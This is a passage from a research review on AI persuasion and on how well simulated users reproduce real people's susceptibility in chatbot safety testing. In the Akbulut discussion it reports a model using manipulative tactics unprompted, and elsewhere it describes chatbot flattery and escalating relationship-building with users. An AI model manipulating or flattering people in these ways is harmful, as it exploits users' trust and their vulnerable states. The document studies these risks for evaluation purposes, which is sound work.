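The researchers then trained a random forest, a statistical model that combines many decision trees, to predict these ratings from people's backgrounds, personalities and conversations. The model explained 34 per cent of the variation in opinion change (R² = 0.34), but its typical error was still about 25 points on a 100-point scale, compared with roughly 31 for predicting the average every time. People who trusted language models more reported greater change, and trust was the strongest predictor. Reported change was also greater among people who were more agreeable, more extraverted or higher in need for cognition, a liking for effortful thought.

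The figure of 0.34 probably overstates how well anyone could identify such people in advance. Some of the information, such as the emotional tone of the conversation, is available only afterwards. A second analysis, a regression that allowed for repeated answers from the same person, attributed only 17 per cent of the variation to the measured characteristics. The random forest may have found patterns that the regression could not. Its score could also have been inflated if the same person's sessions appeared in both the training and test data.

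When the regression also included a separate baseline for each participant, the explained share rose to 55 per cent. The extra 38 percentage points reflect lasting differences between people that their measured characteristics did not explain. Some of these differences could reflect a real tendency to be influenced. But people also differ in how they use rating scales, and someone who gives high ratings to everything would appear to be persuaded every week. A single rating of how much someone has changed does not cancel out this person signal.

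More fundamentally, Talk2AI had no comparison group that discussed an unrelated subject, so its self-reports of opinion change can't show what people would have reported without the persuasive conversation. A trusting, agreeable person may say out of politeness that a chatbot changed their mind, or may credit it with a change that was already under way. Someone else may change their mind without noticing. Participants mostly kept their original convictions from week to week. Carrillo and colleagues interpret the ratings as a sense of having been influenced more than as evidence of stable belief change, which is a much weaker claim than the one in their title.

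The link between need for cognition and susceptibility to AI may depend on how susceptibility is measured. In Talk2AI, people with a higher need for cognition reported more change, but Jones and colleagues found that people with a low need for cognition were more likely to adopt the AI's answer. People who enjoy thinking may be more willing to say that an argument affected them, and also better at finding the flaw in a bad one. The difference could equally come from the topics, since Talk2AI used social issues and Jones and colleagues used questions with correct answers. No experiment has separated these explanations.

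There may be more than one kind of trust in AI. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), emotional trust in an AI and trust in its competence predicted opposite changes in people's confidence in experts. A persona described only as "trusting of AI" doesn't specify which kind of trust the person has.

### A stable trait or a response to the situation

A characteristic associated with a larger effect in one experiment is a moderator. To mark people as easily influenced in general, it would also have to predict larger effects on other topics, with other chatbots and at other times. None of the characteristics above has been shown to do this.

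Hackenburg and colleagues gave models information about the person they were trying to persuade. Depending on the method, this included the person's initial opinion, their reasons for it and nine facts such as age and party. Personalisation added only 0.43 points to an average effect of 8.5. The researchers argue that this supports theories that people respond to messages in broadly similar ways, because tailoring helps only if different messages work on different people.

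People could still differ greatly in overall susceptibility, and the small gain is little evidence either way. If Marian moves 25 points whichever argument a chatbot uses and her neighbour never moves, choosing the best argument for each of them gains nothing. The result does limit how much people differ in *which* argument works, at least given the information the models had and how well they used it.

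Circumstances can also change how much AI moves people. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, gave some participants a short warning that language models can be instructed to persuade and may present information selectively. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warning reduced belief change by 48 per cent. This average could mean either that everyone's beliefs changed about half as much or that about half the participants were no longer persuaded. The difference matters for a simulation because a warning that protects only people at low risk would leave the most serious harm in place.

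Researchers also do not know whether susceptibility in one domain predicts susceptibility in another. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that none of their three domains strongly predicts the others, but they compared average results from separate studies. Researchers would have to test the same people on both investments and medicine, with randomised control conditions for each, to learn whether those who are easily influenced about one are also easily influenced about the other. A simulated user that is gullible about everything therefore rests on the untested assumption that people's susceptibility carries over between domains.

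The people at greatest risk may be too rare to affect any of these results. These experiments recruited voters, students and members of online panels, not people in crisis or with delusional beliefs. If one person in 200 moved 40 points further than everyone else, that group would add only 0.2 points to the average effect. A sample the size of Hackenburg and colleagues' would contain about 385 such people, which is enough to study, but they would be almost impossible to find in the data unless the researchers had asked about whatever set them apart.

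## Simulated reactions to experiments and persuasion compared with human ones

Simulations that answer ordinary questions accurately may still react unrealistically, and experiments can test this directly. Park and colleagues ran the same five experiments on their simulations and their participants. They chose the experiments from a large project that repeats published studies, picking ones that needed only about 1,000 people to detect the effect. One tested how a person's apparent intentions affect how much others blame them, and another tested how fairness affects emotions.

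### Effects that are too large

Park and colleagues measured each effect with Cohen's d, the difference between the treated and untreated groups' average outcomes divided by the standard deviation of the outcome. The human effects ranged from 0.04 to 0.90. The table's last column covers the experiment with the smallest effect, which was not statistically significant among the participants.

| Basis of the simulation | Median ratio of simulated to human effect | Simulated effect where the human effect was 0.04 |
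|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 8.2 | 0.23, significant |
| Self-written paragraph | 5.8 | 0.16, significant |
| Survey answers | 5.5 | −0.16, significant |
| Interview | 5.2 | Not significant |
| Interview and survey answers | 4.9 | Not significant |

Adding interviews and survey answers closed 46 per cent of the gap between demographic personas and people, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 27 to 73 per cent. For interviews alone, the interval just included zero improvement. In the four experiments with a clear human effect, all five types of simulation produced effects roughly twice as large as the human ones, or larger.

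Variance compression explains part of the exaggeration. Let Δ be the difference between the treated and untreated averages, and σ the standard deviation. Then

simulated d / human d = (simulated Δ / human Δ) × (human σ / simulated σ)

If demographic personas got Δ exactly right but their answers had 0.70 times the spread of human answers, as on the survey questions, they would overstate d by a factor of 1.4. Even with the ratio of 0.26 from the economic games, the factor would be only 3.8. Unless the spread of the personas' answers, relative to that of human answers, was even smaller in these experiments than in the games, the personas also reacted too strongly to the treatments.

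The experiment with almost no human effect shows how a persona test could raise a false alarm. An evaluator who relied on demographic personas would conclude that the treatment works. Interview-based agents avoided this error, but a single experiment can't show that they generally do. Simulations based on survey answers alone showed a significant effect in the opposite direction, so the interview-based agents' match with the human result may be due to chance.

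Despite the exaggeration, the simulated effects were in roughly the right order. The correlation between simulated and human effects was 0.92 for agents with interviews and survey answers. With only five experiments, one large effect could account for much of that correlation.

*Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) found the same pattern on a much larger scale. The researchers collected 70 preregistered survey experiments on nationally representative US samples, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. They used GPT-4 to simulate how Americans would respond in each condition, then compared the conditions. GPT-4's predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of human judges, but they consistently overestimated the size of the effects. An earlier working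 paper from the project, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues), reported a correlation of 0.85.

The correlation stayed high for studies that weren't published or posted before GPT-4's training data ended, so exposure to the results during training doesn't explain it. It was lower in a second set of 15 megastudies, which test many treatments together, but still comparable to pooled expert forecasts. The megastudies are more relevant to someone choosing between several versions of a chatbot, which may differ only slightly in how much they influence people.

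Simulations like these could help evaluators decide which chatbot to test on people first. They are much less suitable for estimating how many people a chatbot would affect, or even for planning the human test. The number of participants needed to detect an effect is proportional to 1/d², where d is the effect size, so an evaluator who overestimates the effect by a factor of 4.9 will recruit only about 1/24 of the participants needed.

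### Which groups respond more

Average effects, even if correct, would not show who is most affected. Park and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis for six pairs of groups: liberals and conservatives, Democrats and Republicans, women and men, white and non-white participants, younger and older people, and graduates and non-graduates. Across five experiments, this gave 30 differences in effect between groups.

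| Basis of the simulation | Correlation with human differences | Significant differences out of 30 | Of these, not found in people | Median size relative to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics | −0.06 | 12 | 12 | 5.5 times |
| Interview | 0.28 | 10 | 8 | 2.3 times |
| Interview and survey answers | 0.26 | 12 | 11 | 2.1 times |
| Interview and survey answers, trained model | 0.43 | 6 | 5 | 0.7 times |

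Demographic personas are built from several of the characteristics that define these groups, yet the differences between groups of personas were unrelated to the differences between the same groups of people. A test using personas might therefore make older people look especially easy to influence when they are not. Interview-based agents did better, but most of the group differences they showed did not appear in people either.

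The human results are a weak benchmark because only 2 of the 30 differences were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about 1.5. One of the two had a confidence interval from −0.52 to almost zero, which suggests that differences smaller than about a quarter of a standard deviation would usually go undetected. Some of the simulated differences may therefore be real. The trained model did best, but it had learned from other participants' answers in the same experiments. An evaluator testing a new chatbot would not have those answers.

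Earlier work also suggests that simulations reproduce effects better than differences in effects. According to *The AI interviewer*, Cui and colleagues repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 and reproduced 76 per cent of the main effects but only 47 per cent of the interactions, in which one factor changes the effect of another. Individual susceptibility is similar to an interaction, because the effect of an attempt at influence depends on the characteristics of the person receiving it.

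### Judging a single argument

Unlike most survey experiments, *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) studies attempts to argue people out of an opinion. Its data come from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, where users post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and mark any reply that changes their view. The researchers paired 3,016 successful replies with unsuccessful replies to the same posts. Eight language models then played the original poster and judged each reply separately.

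Agreement between the models and the posters, measured by Cohen's κ, ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5. A κ of 0 means chance-level agreement, and 1 means perfect agreement. Because exactly half of the replies had succeeded, κ here equals twice the accuracy minus one. The best model was therefore right about 59 per cent of the time and the worst about 54 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

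The models also differed greatly in how easily they were persuaded. Their error rates imply that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted about 80 per cent of the replies and GLM-4.7 about 33 per cent. The same chatbot could seem highly persuasive or fairly weak, depending on which model played the user. When the researchers asked Gemini to predict the poster's reaction as an outside observer, it predicted acceptance of only about 20 per cent of the replies. All eight models were more resistant as observers, which suggests that part of their apparent susceptibility comes from tending to agree with whoever is addressing them.

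Emotional appeals had less effect on the models than on people. Replies that relied only on such appeals persuaded 42 per cent of posters but an average of 24 per cent of the models. There were only about 60 of these replies, 1 per cent of the total, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Credibility, such as professional expertise or personal experience, had more effect on the models than on people. The 900 or so replies that combined credibility, emotion and reasoning persuaded 57 per cent of posters and 66 per cent of the models.

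People and models also responded differently to novelty. Posters were more likely to change their minds when a reply used different vocabulary from their post, which the researchers treat as a sign of new content, while the models favored replies with vocabulary closer to the post's. If simulated users share these preferences, tests that rely on them could make a chatbot that appeals to people's feelings look safer than it is, and one that cites experts look more dangerous than it is.

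Chen and colleagues gave the models no information about the posters beyond the post. Their results therefore describe the models' default reactions, and interviews might correct some of those reactions. The human labels are also imperfect, because a reply that failed at first may have persuaded the poster later in the discussion.

### A simulator that keeps track of beliefs

Researchers can calculate the change in belief separately and use a model only to handle language, rather than asking it to decide whether an argument works. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) built a simulator of this kind in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*. It uses a Bayesian network, a set of beliefs linked by probabilities, so that a change in one alters the others. For the claim that social media are making people stupid, a linked belief might be that short-video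 feeds reduce attention span. The researchers built networks for 27 claims, averaging about 3.5 belief nodes each.

A simulated conversation proceeds as follows:

1. The simulator starts with a low, medium or high belief in the claim, plus some random variation. It also receives one of three types of susceptibility, and responds only to logic, only to emotion or only to authority.
2. When the persuader sends a message, a language model splits it into separate arguments. It scores how strongly each one supports the persuader's side, which beliefs it bears on, and how far it relies on logic, emotion or authority.
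3. The simulator treats each argument as a small piece of evidence, weighted by its relevance and by the assigned susceptibility, and adjusts the probabilities in the network.
4. A language model writes the simulated person's reply from the updated beliefs, the extracted arguments and the conversation so far. The next message starts the process again at step 2.

For comparison, Moore and colleagues recorded 255 conversations between people and chatbots. In most of them, GPT-5 argued against the person's initial position for four turns. Participants rated their agreement with a claim from 0 to 100 before the conversation, after each of the chatbot's messages and at the end. In control conversations, participants discussed an unrelated topic, such as whether dogs are better than cats.

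Judging by the ratings, some people may be much more susceptible than others. A clustering algorithm split 84 participants into 44 whose ratings moved by an average of 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1 and 40 whose ratings moved by an average of 0.44. Ratings in the second group typically changed a lot early on and then moved partway back. But such an algorithm can split a smooth range of changes into two groups, and Moore and colleagues acknowledge that their groups mostly reflect how far people moved.

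The evidence that the simulator behaves like these people is mixed. A language model rated 50 of its conversations at 81.3 out of 100 for human likeness, compared with 80.0 for real conversations and 64.7 for those of an ordinary prompted model. These ratings measure how human the conversations look to another language model, which is weaker evidence than accurately predicting what someone will believe.

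The researchers tested prediction with 76 people who had also rated the linked beliefs for one claim. They started each simulator from a person's approximate beliefs and compared the results with those of a real person who had started in the same range. The average error was 0.143 for the Bayesian simulator, 0.145 for both prompted models and 0.151 when another participant served as the prediction. These differences are small, and even a simulator that always predicted the average change would have a lower error than another participant, because a randomly chosen person adds their own deviation from the average to the error.

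The simulators differed more in a test where the persuader gave no reasons and just repeated that the claim was true or false. An ordinary prompted model began with a belief of 0.03 in government censorship of the internet. It stayed at 0.03 when GPT-5 argued against its position, but rose to 0.92 after the bare assertions. Across all claims, the bare assertions moved both prompted models more than GPT-5's arguments did, but moved the Bayesian simulator less.

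This changed which AI system looked most persuasive. Among six persuaders, bare assertion ranked first or second when tested on the prompted models and last when tested on the Bayesian simulator. Every human participant talked to GPT-5, so bare assertion was not tested on people, but it would be surprising if it persuaded them better than leading models do.

The Bayesian simulator cannot yet identify vulnerable people, because its creators assign its susceptibilities instead of measuring them. Its three types may also be unrealistic. One responds only to appeals to authority, but such appeals were associated with less persuasion among 32 of Moore and colleagues' participants and in 750 earlier debates.

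### Personas as targets of persuasion

*Ψ-Bench* (Han, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives each simulated user a detailed constructed profile, including personality traits and a speaking style. It covers debates, psychological counselling and everyday requests. For the debates, a language model generates the profile from statistics about a real ChangeMyView poster, such as the topics they read and the kinds of words they use. DeepSeek-v3.2 plays the user, and the same model then rates from 1 to 9 how much the AI system under test influenced that user.

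To check the simulated users, Han and colleagues removed the poster's last message from real debates and had the model write a replacement. They then tested whether they could still tell from the rebuilt conversations which debates had changed the poster's mind. When a successful debate was compared with an unsuccessful one, the successful one was rated higher 66.9 per cent of the time with the profile and 60.5 per cent without it. The figure was 96.0 per cent for the original conversations, and guessing would give 50 per cent. Even with the profile, the simulated reply lost most of the information about whether the person was persuaded.

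Simulated users may also respond too strongly to personalised arguments. When the tested systems could read the user's profile, their persuasion scores rose by 18 per cent on average. In Hackenburg's experiments with real people, personalisation added only about 5 per cent to the average effect. The two measures are very different, so the comparison is rough. A plausible reason for the gap is that the profile contains everything that makes a simulated user distinctive, whereas a few facts about a real person leave out most of what matters about them.

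A simulated user can also change how the tested system behaves. Akbulut and colleagues generated extra conversations about public policy between their model and simulated participants. The model used manipulative tactics more often than it did with real people, whether or not its instructions called for them. The researchers think this is probably because simulated participants converse differently. A safety test with simulated users can therefore overstate how often a system tries to manipulate people and misjudge how often it succeeds.

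### Conversations over many turns

Small differences in behaviour can build up as a conversation continues. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 530 people from 52 countries talk with four chatbots and rank them, then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. They gave GPT-4o each participant's demographics and the participant's own description of their values and of how they wanted an AI to behave. The conversations covered four kinds of subject, including emotional wellbeing, and usually lasted about five turns.

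The simulated users reproduced the overall popularity of the four chatbots with a correlation of 0.98, but were poor at predicting individual preferences. They picked the participant's favourite 32 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. This rose to 40 per cent when they read the participant's real conversations instead of holding their own. Participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on the favourite 69 per cent of the time.

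Part of the error came from the order of the chatbots in the prompt and was unrelated to the person being simulated. The simulated users ranked the first chatbot in their prompt as the best 45 per cent of the time, and the last one only 7 per cent of the time. People showed only a slight preference for the last position.

The simulated users were also much more agreeable than the participants. On a scale from 1 to 10, a language model rated the simulated users' flattery and eagerness to agree at 3.4, compared with 1.2 for the participants. It rated their attempts to build a relationship with the chatbot at 4.4, compared with 2.2 for the participants. The simulated users' conversations were also less varied, especially on emotional wellbeing, where the participants differed most from one another.

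These habits matter for risks that build up gradually, such as dependence on a chatbot. In the human conversations, when either the person or the chatbot became more flattering, the other tended to do the same in the next message. With simulated users, the chatbot became less flattering after the user became more flattering. Attempts to build a relationship followed a similar pattern. A simulated test could begin with an unusually warm user and still fail to reproduce the escalation that makes a long conversation dangerous.

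GPT-4o is an old model, and Kirk and colleagues measured preferences instead of changes in belief. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) tested newer models on a reaction closer to resistance. It used 1,777 real conversations in which ChatGPT had clearly challenged or endorsed an opinion the user expressed. Simulated users continued each conversation from the same point, and a language model judged whether the next message pushed back.

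| User | Pushback after a challenge | Pushback after an endorsement | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% | 12.3 points |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% | 0 points |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% | 8.2 points |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% | 19.8 points |

The real users are the same ones as in the comparison with Luna, but Opus 5.5, the model behind Park and colleagues' interview-based agents, was tested on fewer than 200 of the conversations. As with susceptibility, the important figure is the difference between two conditions, in this case whether the chatbot agreed or disagreed with the user. Luna pushed back too often overall, and its rate did not depend on the condition. Opus 5.5 pushed back about twice as often as people, but its rate did change when the chatbot disagreed.

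Luna reacted mainly to whether the chatbot was right. After a challenge, Luna pushed back 21 per cent of the time when a judge considered the chatbot correct and 49 per cent when the judge considered it wrong. Real users pushed back 19 and 24 per cent of the time, respectively. In one conversation, the chatbot endorsed a user's mistaken argument about black holes. The real user repeated the argument, while Luna corrected the opinion it was supposed to hold.

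Such a simulator could seriously underestimate the danger of false claims. If a chatbot misdescribed the fees on an annuity, a simulated Marian might spot the error because the model has information about how annuities work, while the real Marian would miss it. When Huang told Luna to use only knowledge the user had shown, Luna corrected its own mistaken opinions less often but still disputed challenges that the judge considered wrong. Showing Luna real users' replies from similar conversations did not make it more sensitive to disagreement.

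Huang tested only the next message, and language models judged both the replies and the correctness of the chatbot's claims. The real users chose their own topics, so those the chatbot challenged may have differed from those it endorsed. Even so, the models varied enough that evaluators should measure how their own simulator responds to disagreement before relying on it.

### A direct test on the same people

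The most informative test would be to build agents from long interviews with people, expose both the agents and those people to an AI system's influence over several sessions, and compare whose views changed. No such study appears to have been published, though the closest ones each include part of this design.

| Study | People with matching simulations | Information about each person | What both faced |
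|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | 1,052 | Two-hour interview and survey answers | Five survey experiments |
| Deng and colleagues | 293 | Half-hour interview, demographics and trait scores | Advertisements and marketing claims |
| Kirk and colleagues | 530 | Demographics and written self-descriptions | Conversations with four chatbots that were not trying to persuade them |
| Han and colleagues | 5 | Self-written profile | Debates with a persuasive chatbot |

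Of the studies compared here, the one by Han and colleagues tests the type of influence closest to this report's subject. Five people described themselves and then debated a chatbot, and simulated users built from their descriptions debated the same chatbot. Across 50 conversations, the average persuasion score was 4.94 for people and 4.77 for their simulations, with a correlation of 0.45.

Five people are too few to show whether the simulations identified who was easiest to persuade. Some of the correlation may also come from the topics, since an opinion that is easy to change in a person may be easy to change in a simulation of anyone. A language model assigned the scores after reading the conversations, and there was no control condition to show what people would have believed without the debate.

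*Talk2AI* (2026), the dataset behind Carrillo and colleagues' analysis, contains more than 30,000 conversational turns and could provide the human data for a partial test of simulated influence over several sessions. Researchers could build a digital twin from a person's psychological profile and first conversation, then use it to predict that person's ratings from the later weeks. Without a comparison group, the test would cover reported influence but not susceptibility.

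A full test would need a large sample. Suppose final ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, true susceptibility has a standard deviation of 10, and the agents' predictions correlate with true susceptibility at 0.3. If predictions and susceptibility are both normally distributed, the half of people the agents rank as more susceptible would move about 4.8 points further than the other half. Researchers would need about 3,400 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference. They would need only about 860, fewer than Park and colleagues interviewed, if ratings from before the conversation explained three-quarters of the variation in final ratings.

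Repeated sessions would also test whether earlier conversations change agents as they change people. An interview records someone before the influence begins, so the agent would need to remember each conversation and learn from it realistically. Marian might grow fonder of a patient chatbot every week, or stop trusting it after one piece of advice went wrong.

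## Accuracy for under-represented groups and rare profiles

Comparing agents with the people they represent shows how well a simulation works only for the kinds of people who took part. The simulation may be less accurate for some demographic groups, such as people with little education, than for others. It may also include nobody like the people most at risk, in which case its accuracy for everyone else doesn't show how well it would work for them. Solving one problem does not solve the other. For example, a sample could represent every race and income level equally well without including anyone in a mental health crisis.

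### Accuracy gaps between demographic groups

Park and colleagues measured how evenly their simulations worked across groups by subtracting the lowest group's average accuracy from the highest group's. The table gives these gaps in percentage points for the General Social Survey. The last column gives the same gap for how consistently participants answered when they retook the survey two weeks later, because people who answer less consistently are harder for any simulation to predict.

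| Groups compared | Demographic persona | Interview | Interview and survey answers | Participants' own retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political ideology (7 groups) | 7.9 | 6.9 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Education (5 groups) | 6.9 | 4.0 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Family income (3 groups) | 3.7 | 2.7 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| Race (3 groups) | 1.8 | 3.6 | 2.9 | 3.7 |
| Gender (2 groups) | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.4 |

When the simulation combined interviews and survey answers, none of these gaps was larger than the participants' own. The gap for religious attendance was an exception to the general improvement, growing from 2.7 points with demographic personas to 3.9 with the combined simulation.

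Interviews alone narrowed the accuracy gaps by education and income, but the reduction for ideology was not statistically significant, and the gap by race doubled. Interviews still improved accuracy for every racial group, though some gained more than others. Average accuracy with interviews was 69.4 per cent, so a gap of 3.6 points puts the lowest group at 65.8 per cent or above. With demographic personas, the average was 60.4 per cent, so a gap of 1.8 points puts the highest group at 62.2 per cent or below.

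Survey answers alone produced smaller gaps than interviews in every row, including 4.5 points for ideology and 1.7 for education. One possible reason is that a questionnaire collects the same information from everyone, while the amount an interview collects depends on how much the person says. Participants' interview answers averaged 6,500 words, with a standard deviation of about 2,500. When someone says little, the model has less information about them and may rely on a stereotype.

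Some of these gaps are uncertain because the groups are small or broad. Only about 24 participants had not finished high school, and the education gap for the combined simulation was no larger than randomly assigned group labels could produce. The income comparison puts every family with $25,000 or more in one group, about four-fifths of the sample by the recruitment firm's figures, so it can't show whether the simulation works better for rich families than for those on modest incomes.

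Peng and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict each digital twin's accuracy from the person's demographics. They found that the twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate political views and moderate religious attendance. Participants answered the new studies only once, so some of the difference could reflect how consistently each group answers.

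Variance compression may partly explain the advantage for moderates. If simulated answers bunch near the middle of a scale, they will be closer to the real answers of people who are also near the middle. The same bias would make a simulation less accurate for anyone with unusual answers, whatever their demographic group.

More detailed information about participants narrowed the accuracy gap between education levels in Park and colleagues' study, but Peng and colleagues' detailed twins were still more accurate for better-educated people. The overlap between the personal material and the test questions could again explain the difference between the studies.

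The evidence on accuracy gaps between groups is mixed for short demographic descriptions. In *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026) had two small open-weight models answer 31 questions from the World Values Survey as US respondents, with and without eight facts about each person. For one model, Qwen3-4B, adding the facts narrowed the gaps by education and race but did not close them. Accuracy rose from 33.7 to 36.1 per cent for the least educated respondents and stayed at 41.3 per cent for the most educated. It rose from 35.2 to 36.8 per cent for Black respondents and from 40.3 to 40.7 per cent for white respondents.

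Taday Morocho and colleagues warn that adding a persona tends to shift accuracy most in the smallest groups, but chance could produce many of these shifts. For example, Qwen3-4B's accuracy for farm owners rose by 5.9 points, but there were only four of them with 31 questions each, so the rise amounts to about seven answers. The other model, Llama 2, dates from 2023, so the study is also weak evidence about the models evaluators would use now.

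A simulation with no accuracy gap between groups can still misrepresent the people within them. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) warn in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* that models can flatten groups, making their members seem more alike than they are. Suppose 60 per cent of older people and 60 per cent of younger people trust their bank, and a simulation makes everyone trust their bank. It is 60 per cent accurate for both age groups, so the gap is zero, but it includes nobody like the 40 per cent of each group who don't trust their bank. If the people at risk differ from most others of their age, as Marian does, comparing accuracy across age groups will not show that they are missing.

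### Differences in how people talk to an AI system

Survey accuracy also doesn't measure how people write and speak, which can change how an AI system treats them. In *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), people from four countries attempted customer service tasks, such as changing an order, with an AI agent running on GPT-4o. The study compared the agent's success rate with these people to its success rate when GPT-4o also played the customer. The US participants were white speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, a dialect with its own grammar and pronunciation.

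The researchers sorted 18 tasks into six levels of difficulty. At each level, they calculated the absolute difference between the agent's success rates with real and simulated users. The last column below shows the average of these differences.

| Participants | Agent's success rate with people | Average difference from simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 points |
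| African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 points |
| Standard American English, 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 points |
| African American Vernacular English, 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 points |
| India, 18 to 34 | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
| Kenya, 18 to 34 | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
| Nigeria, 18 to 34 | 43.7% | 17.6 points |

The agent succeeded less often with speakers of African American Vernacular English, and the simulated users predicted these speakers' results less accurately. The difference in success between dialects remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Differences in success between countries were not significant.

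Part of the last column is noise, particularly for the smaller groups. Most groups covering a single age range had about 40 people who each did four tasks, or roughly 27 conversations at each difficulty level. If the true success rate is p and there are n conversations, chance alone creates an average difference of about 0.8 × √(p(1 − p)/n). With p near 0.45 and n = 27, that is almost 8 points, even for a perfect simulation. For all ages together, the difference due to chance falls to between 4 and 5 points, so noise is unlikely to explain the difference between 11.7 and 20.3.

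Seshadri and colleagues compared every group with the same simulated users, whose instructions contained no cues about identity. The study therefore shows which groups a generic simulated user represents worst, but not whether a demographic persona or an interview would represent them better.

The simulated users were also unusually polite, using words such as "please" and "thank you" in 39.2 per cent of their messages, compared with 19.9 per cent of people's. The researchers also examined a sample of 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users. They blamed the user alone for 62 per cent of the failures with people and 40 per cent of those with simulated users. People misread instructions or followed only some of them. A careful simulated user would not reproduce the risk to someone who misunderstands the terms of an annuity.

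Telling the simulated users to be less polite reduced the mismatch for some of the worst-represented groups. Interviews could supply a more individual style, but the way participants spoke contributed little to accuracy in Park and colleagues' study. Replacing each transcript with a bullet-point summary of its content lowered accuracy on the General Social Survey by only 0.7 percentage points. Wording matters more in a conversation, because the chatbot responds to it, so evaluators would need to check that an agent built from someone's interview also writes to a chatbot as that person does.

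### Who sits for a two-hour interview

Participants in Park and colleagues' study belonged to an online panel, spoke English, and had a microphone and two hours to spare. People who had not finished high school made up 2.3 per cent of the sample (about 24 people), against a target of 10.6 per cent (about 112). People aged 65 or over made up 16.4 per cent, against a target of 20.7 per cent, and only about 30 participants were 75 or older.

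Weighting can correct some of this imbalance. For example, each of the 24 people without a high school degree could count as 4.6 people. But then a few unusual answers would have a large effect on the results, and weighting can't make up for kinds of people who are missing from the sample.

The recruitment targets covered age, gender, race, region, education and party, but not loneliness, recent bereavement, mental illness or heavy use of chatbots. A panel could therefore meet its target for older women entirely with women who have busy social lives. By the recruitment firm's count, 1,458 people finished the first round and 1,052 of them, or 72 per cent, finished the second. People who had a serious personal crisis between the rounds would have been less likely to return.

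Participants also knew beforehand that the interviewer was an AI. People who dislike talking to machines may have declined, which would leave a sample unusually comfortable with chatbots. It is hard to guess whether that makes the sample more or less susceptible to AI influence than the public.

Park and colleagues interviewed people only in English, and Seshadri and colleagues tested only in English, even in India, Kenya and Nigeria. So neither study can show how well a simulation would represent someone who confides in a chatbot in Spanish or Hindi.

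Interviews seem to capture people's distress well when distressed people take part. Claude Opus 5.5 searched 200 transcripts from Park and colleagues' study and found that people had stated or implied 84 per cent of their questionnaire answers about neuroticism (the tendency towards anxiety and low mood), compared with 29 per cent of those about openness to experience. Recruiting people in distress may therefore be a bigger obstacle than the interview itself.

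### How many rare people a sample can contain

Even a random sample of 1,052 people would contain few with a rare profile. If a share p of adults have the profile, a random sample of n adults contains n × p of them on average and has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of containing none. A sample of 1,052 would contain about ten people, on average, with a profile found in 1 per cent of adults. For a profile found in 0.1 per cent, it would contain about one on average, with a 35 per cent chance of containing none.

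Vulnerable profiles quickly become rare as they combine more traits. If one adult in ten is recently bereaved, one in ten is isolated, one in ten has little experience with money, and these traits are independent, only one adult in a thousand has all three. In reality, people with one of these traits may be more likely to have the others, which would make the combination more common.

OpenAI estimates that, in a given week, 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT users show signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15 per cent express suicidal intent, and 0.15 per cent show signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot, according to Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*. Dataconomy's *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (2025) describes this attachment as repeated reliance on ChatGPT for emotional support.

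OpenAI called conversations that raise safety concerns "extremely rare", but ChatGPT had over 800 million weekly users at the time. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* puts the numbers at 560,000 people a week with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million whose conversations suggest suicidal planning or intent. Because one person can belong to more than one category, the total share is between 0.15 and 0.37 per cent. A random sample of 1,052 users would include, on average, two to four such people in any week.

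These figures date from October 2025, and the models and the number of users have changed since then. They count signs that the company detected in conversations, not diagnoses, and they miss people who hide their distress. More people will show such signs at some point in a year than in any single week. Most importantly, the figures do not measure susceptibility, since someone attached to a chatbot may still ignore its financial advice.

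The table shows the same calculation for different shares. The last two columns give the number of random interviews needed to expect 50 people with the profile, and the cost of those interviews at Park and colleagues' rate of $90 each.

| Share with the profile | Expected number in 1,052 | Chance of none | Interviews to expect 50 | Payments to participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.5 | Below 0.01% | 5,000 | $450,000 |
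| 0.15% | 1.6 | 21% | 33,300 | $3.0 million |
| 0.1% | 1.1 | 35% | 50,000 | $4.5 million |
| 0.07% | 0.7 | 48% | 71,400 | $6.4 million |

The real numbers are probably worse, because people in crisis may be less willing or able to take part. If people with a profile found in 0.1 per cent of adults are half as likely as others to volunteer, the chance that the sample includes none of them rises from 35 to 59 per cent.

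Ten people would still be too few to measure how a chatbot affects them. Suppose researchers randomly assign five to a persuasive chatbot and five to a control conversation, and final ratings on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25 points. The difference between the groups would have a standard error of about 16 points, so an effect would have to be at least 44 points for the study to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. With 50 people, an effect of about 20 points would be enough. A test on ten of these people could therefore miss large errors in a simulation of them.

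### Deliberate oversampling

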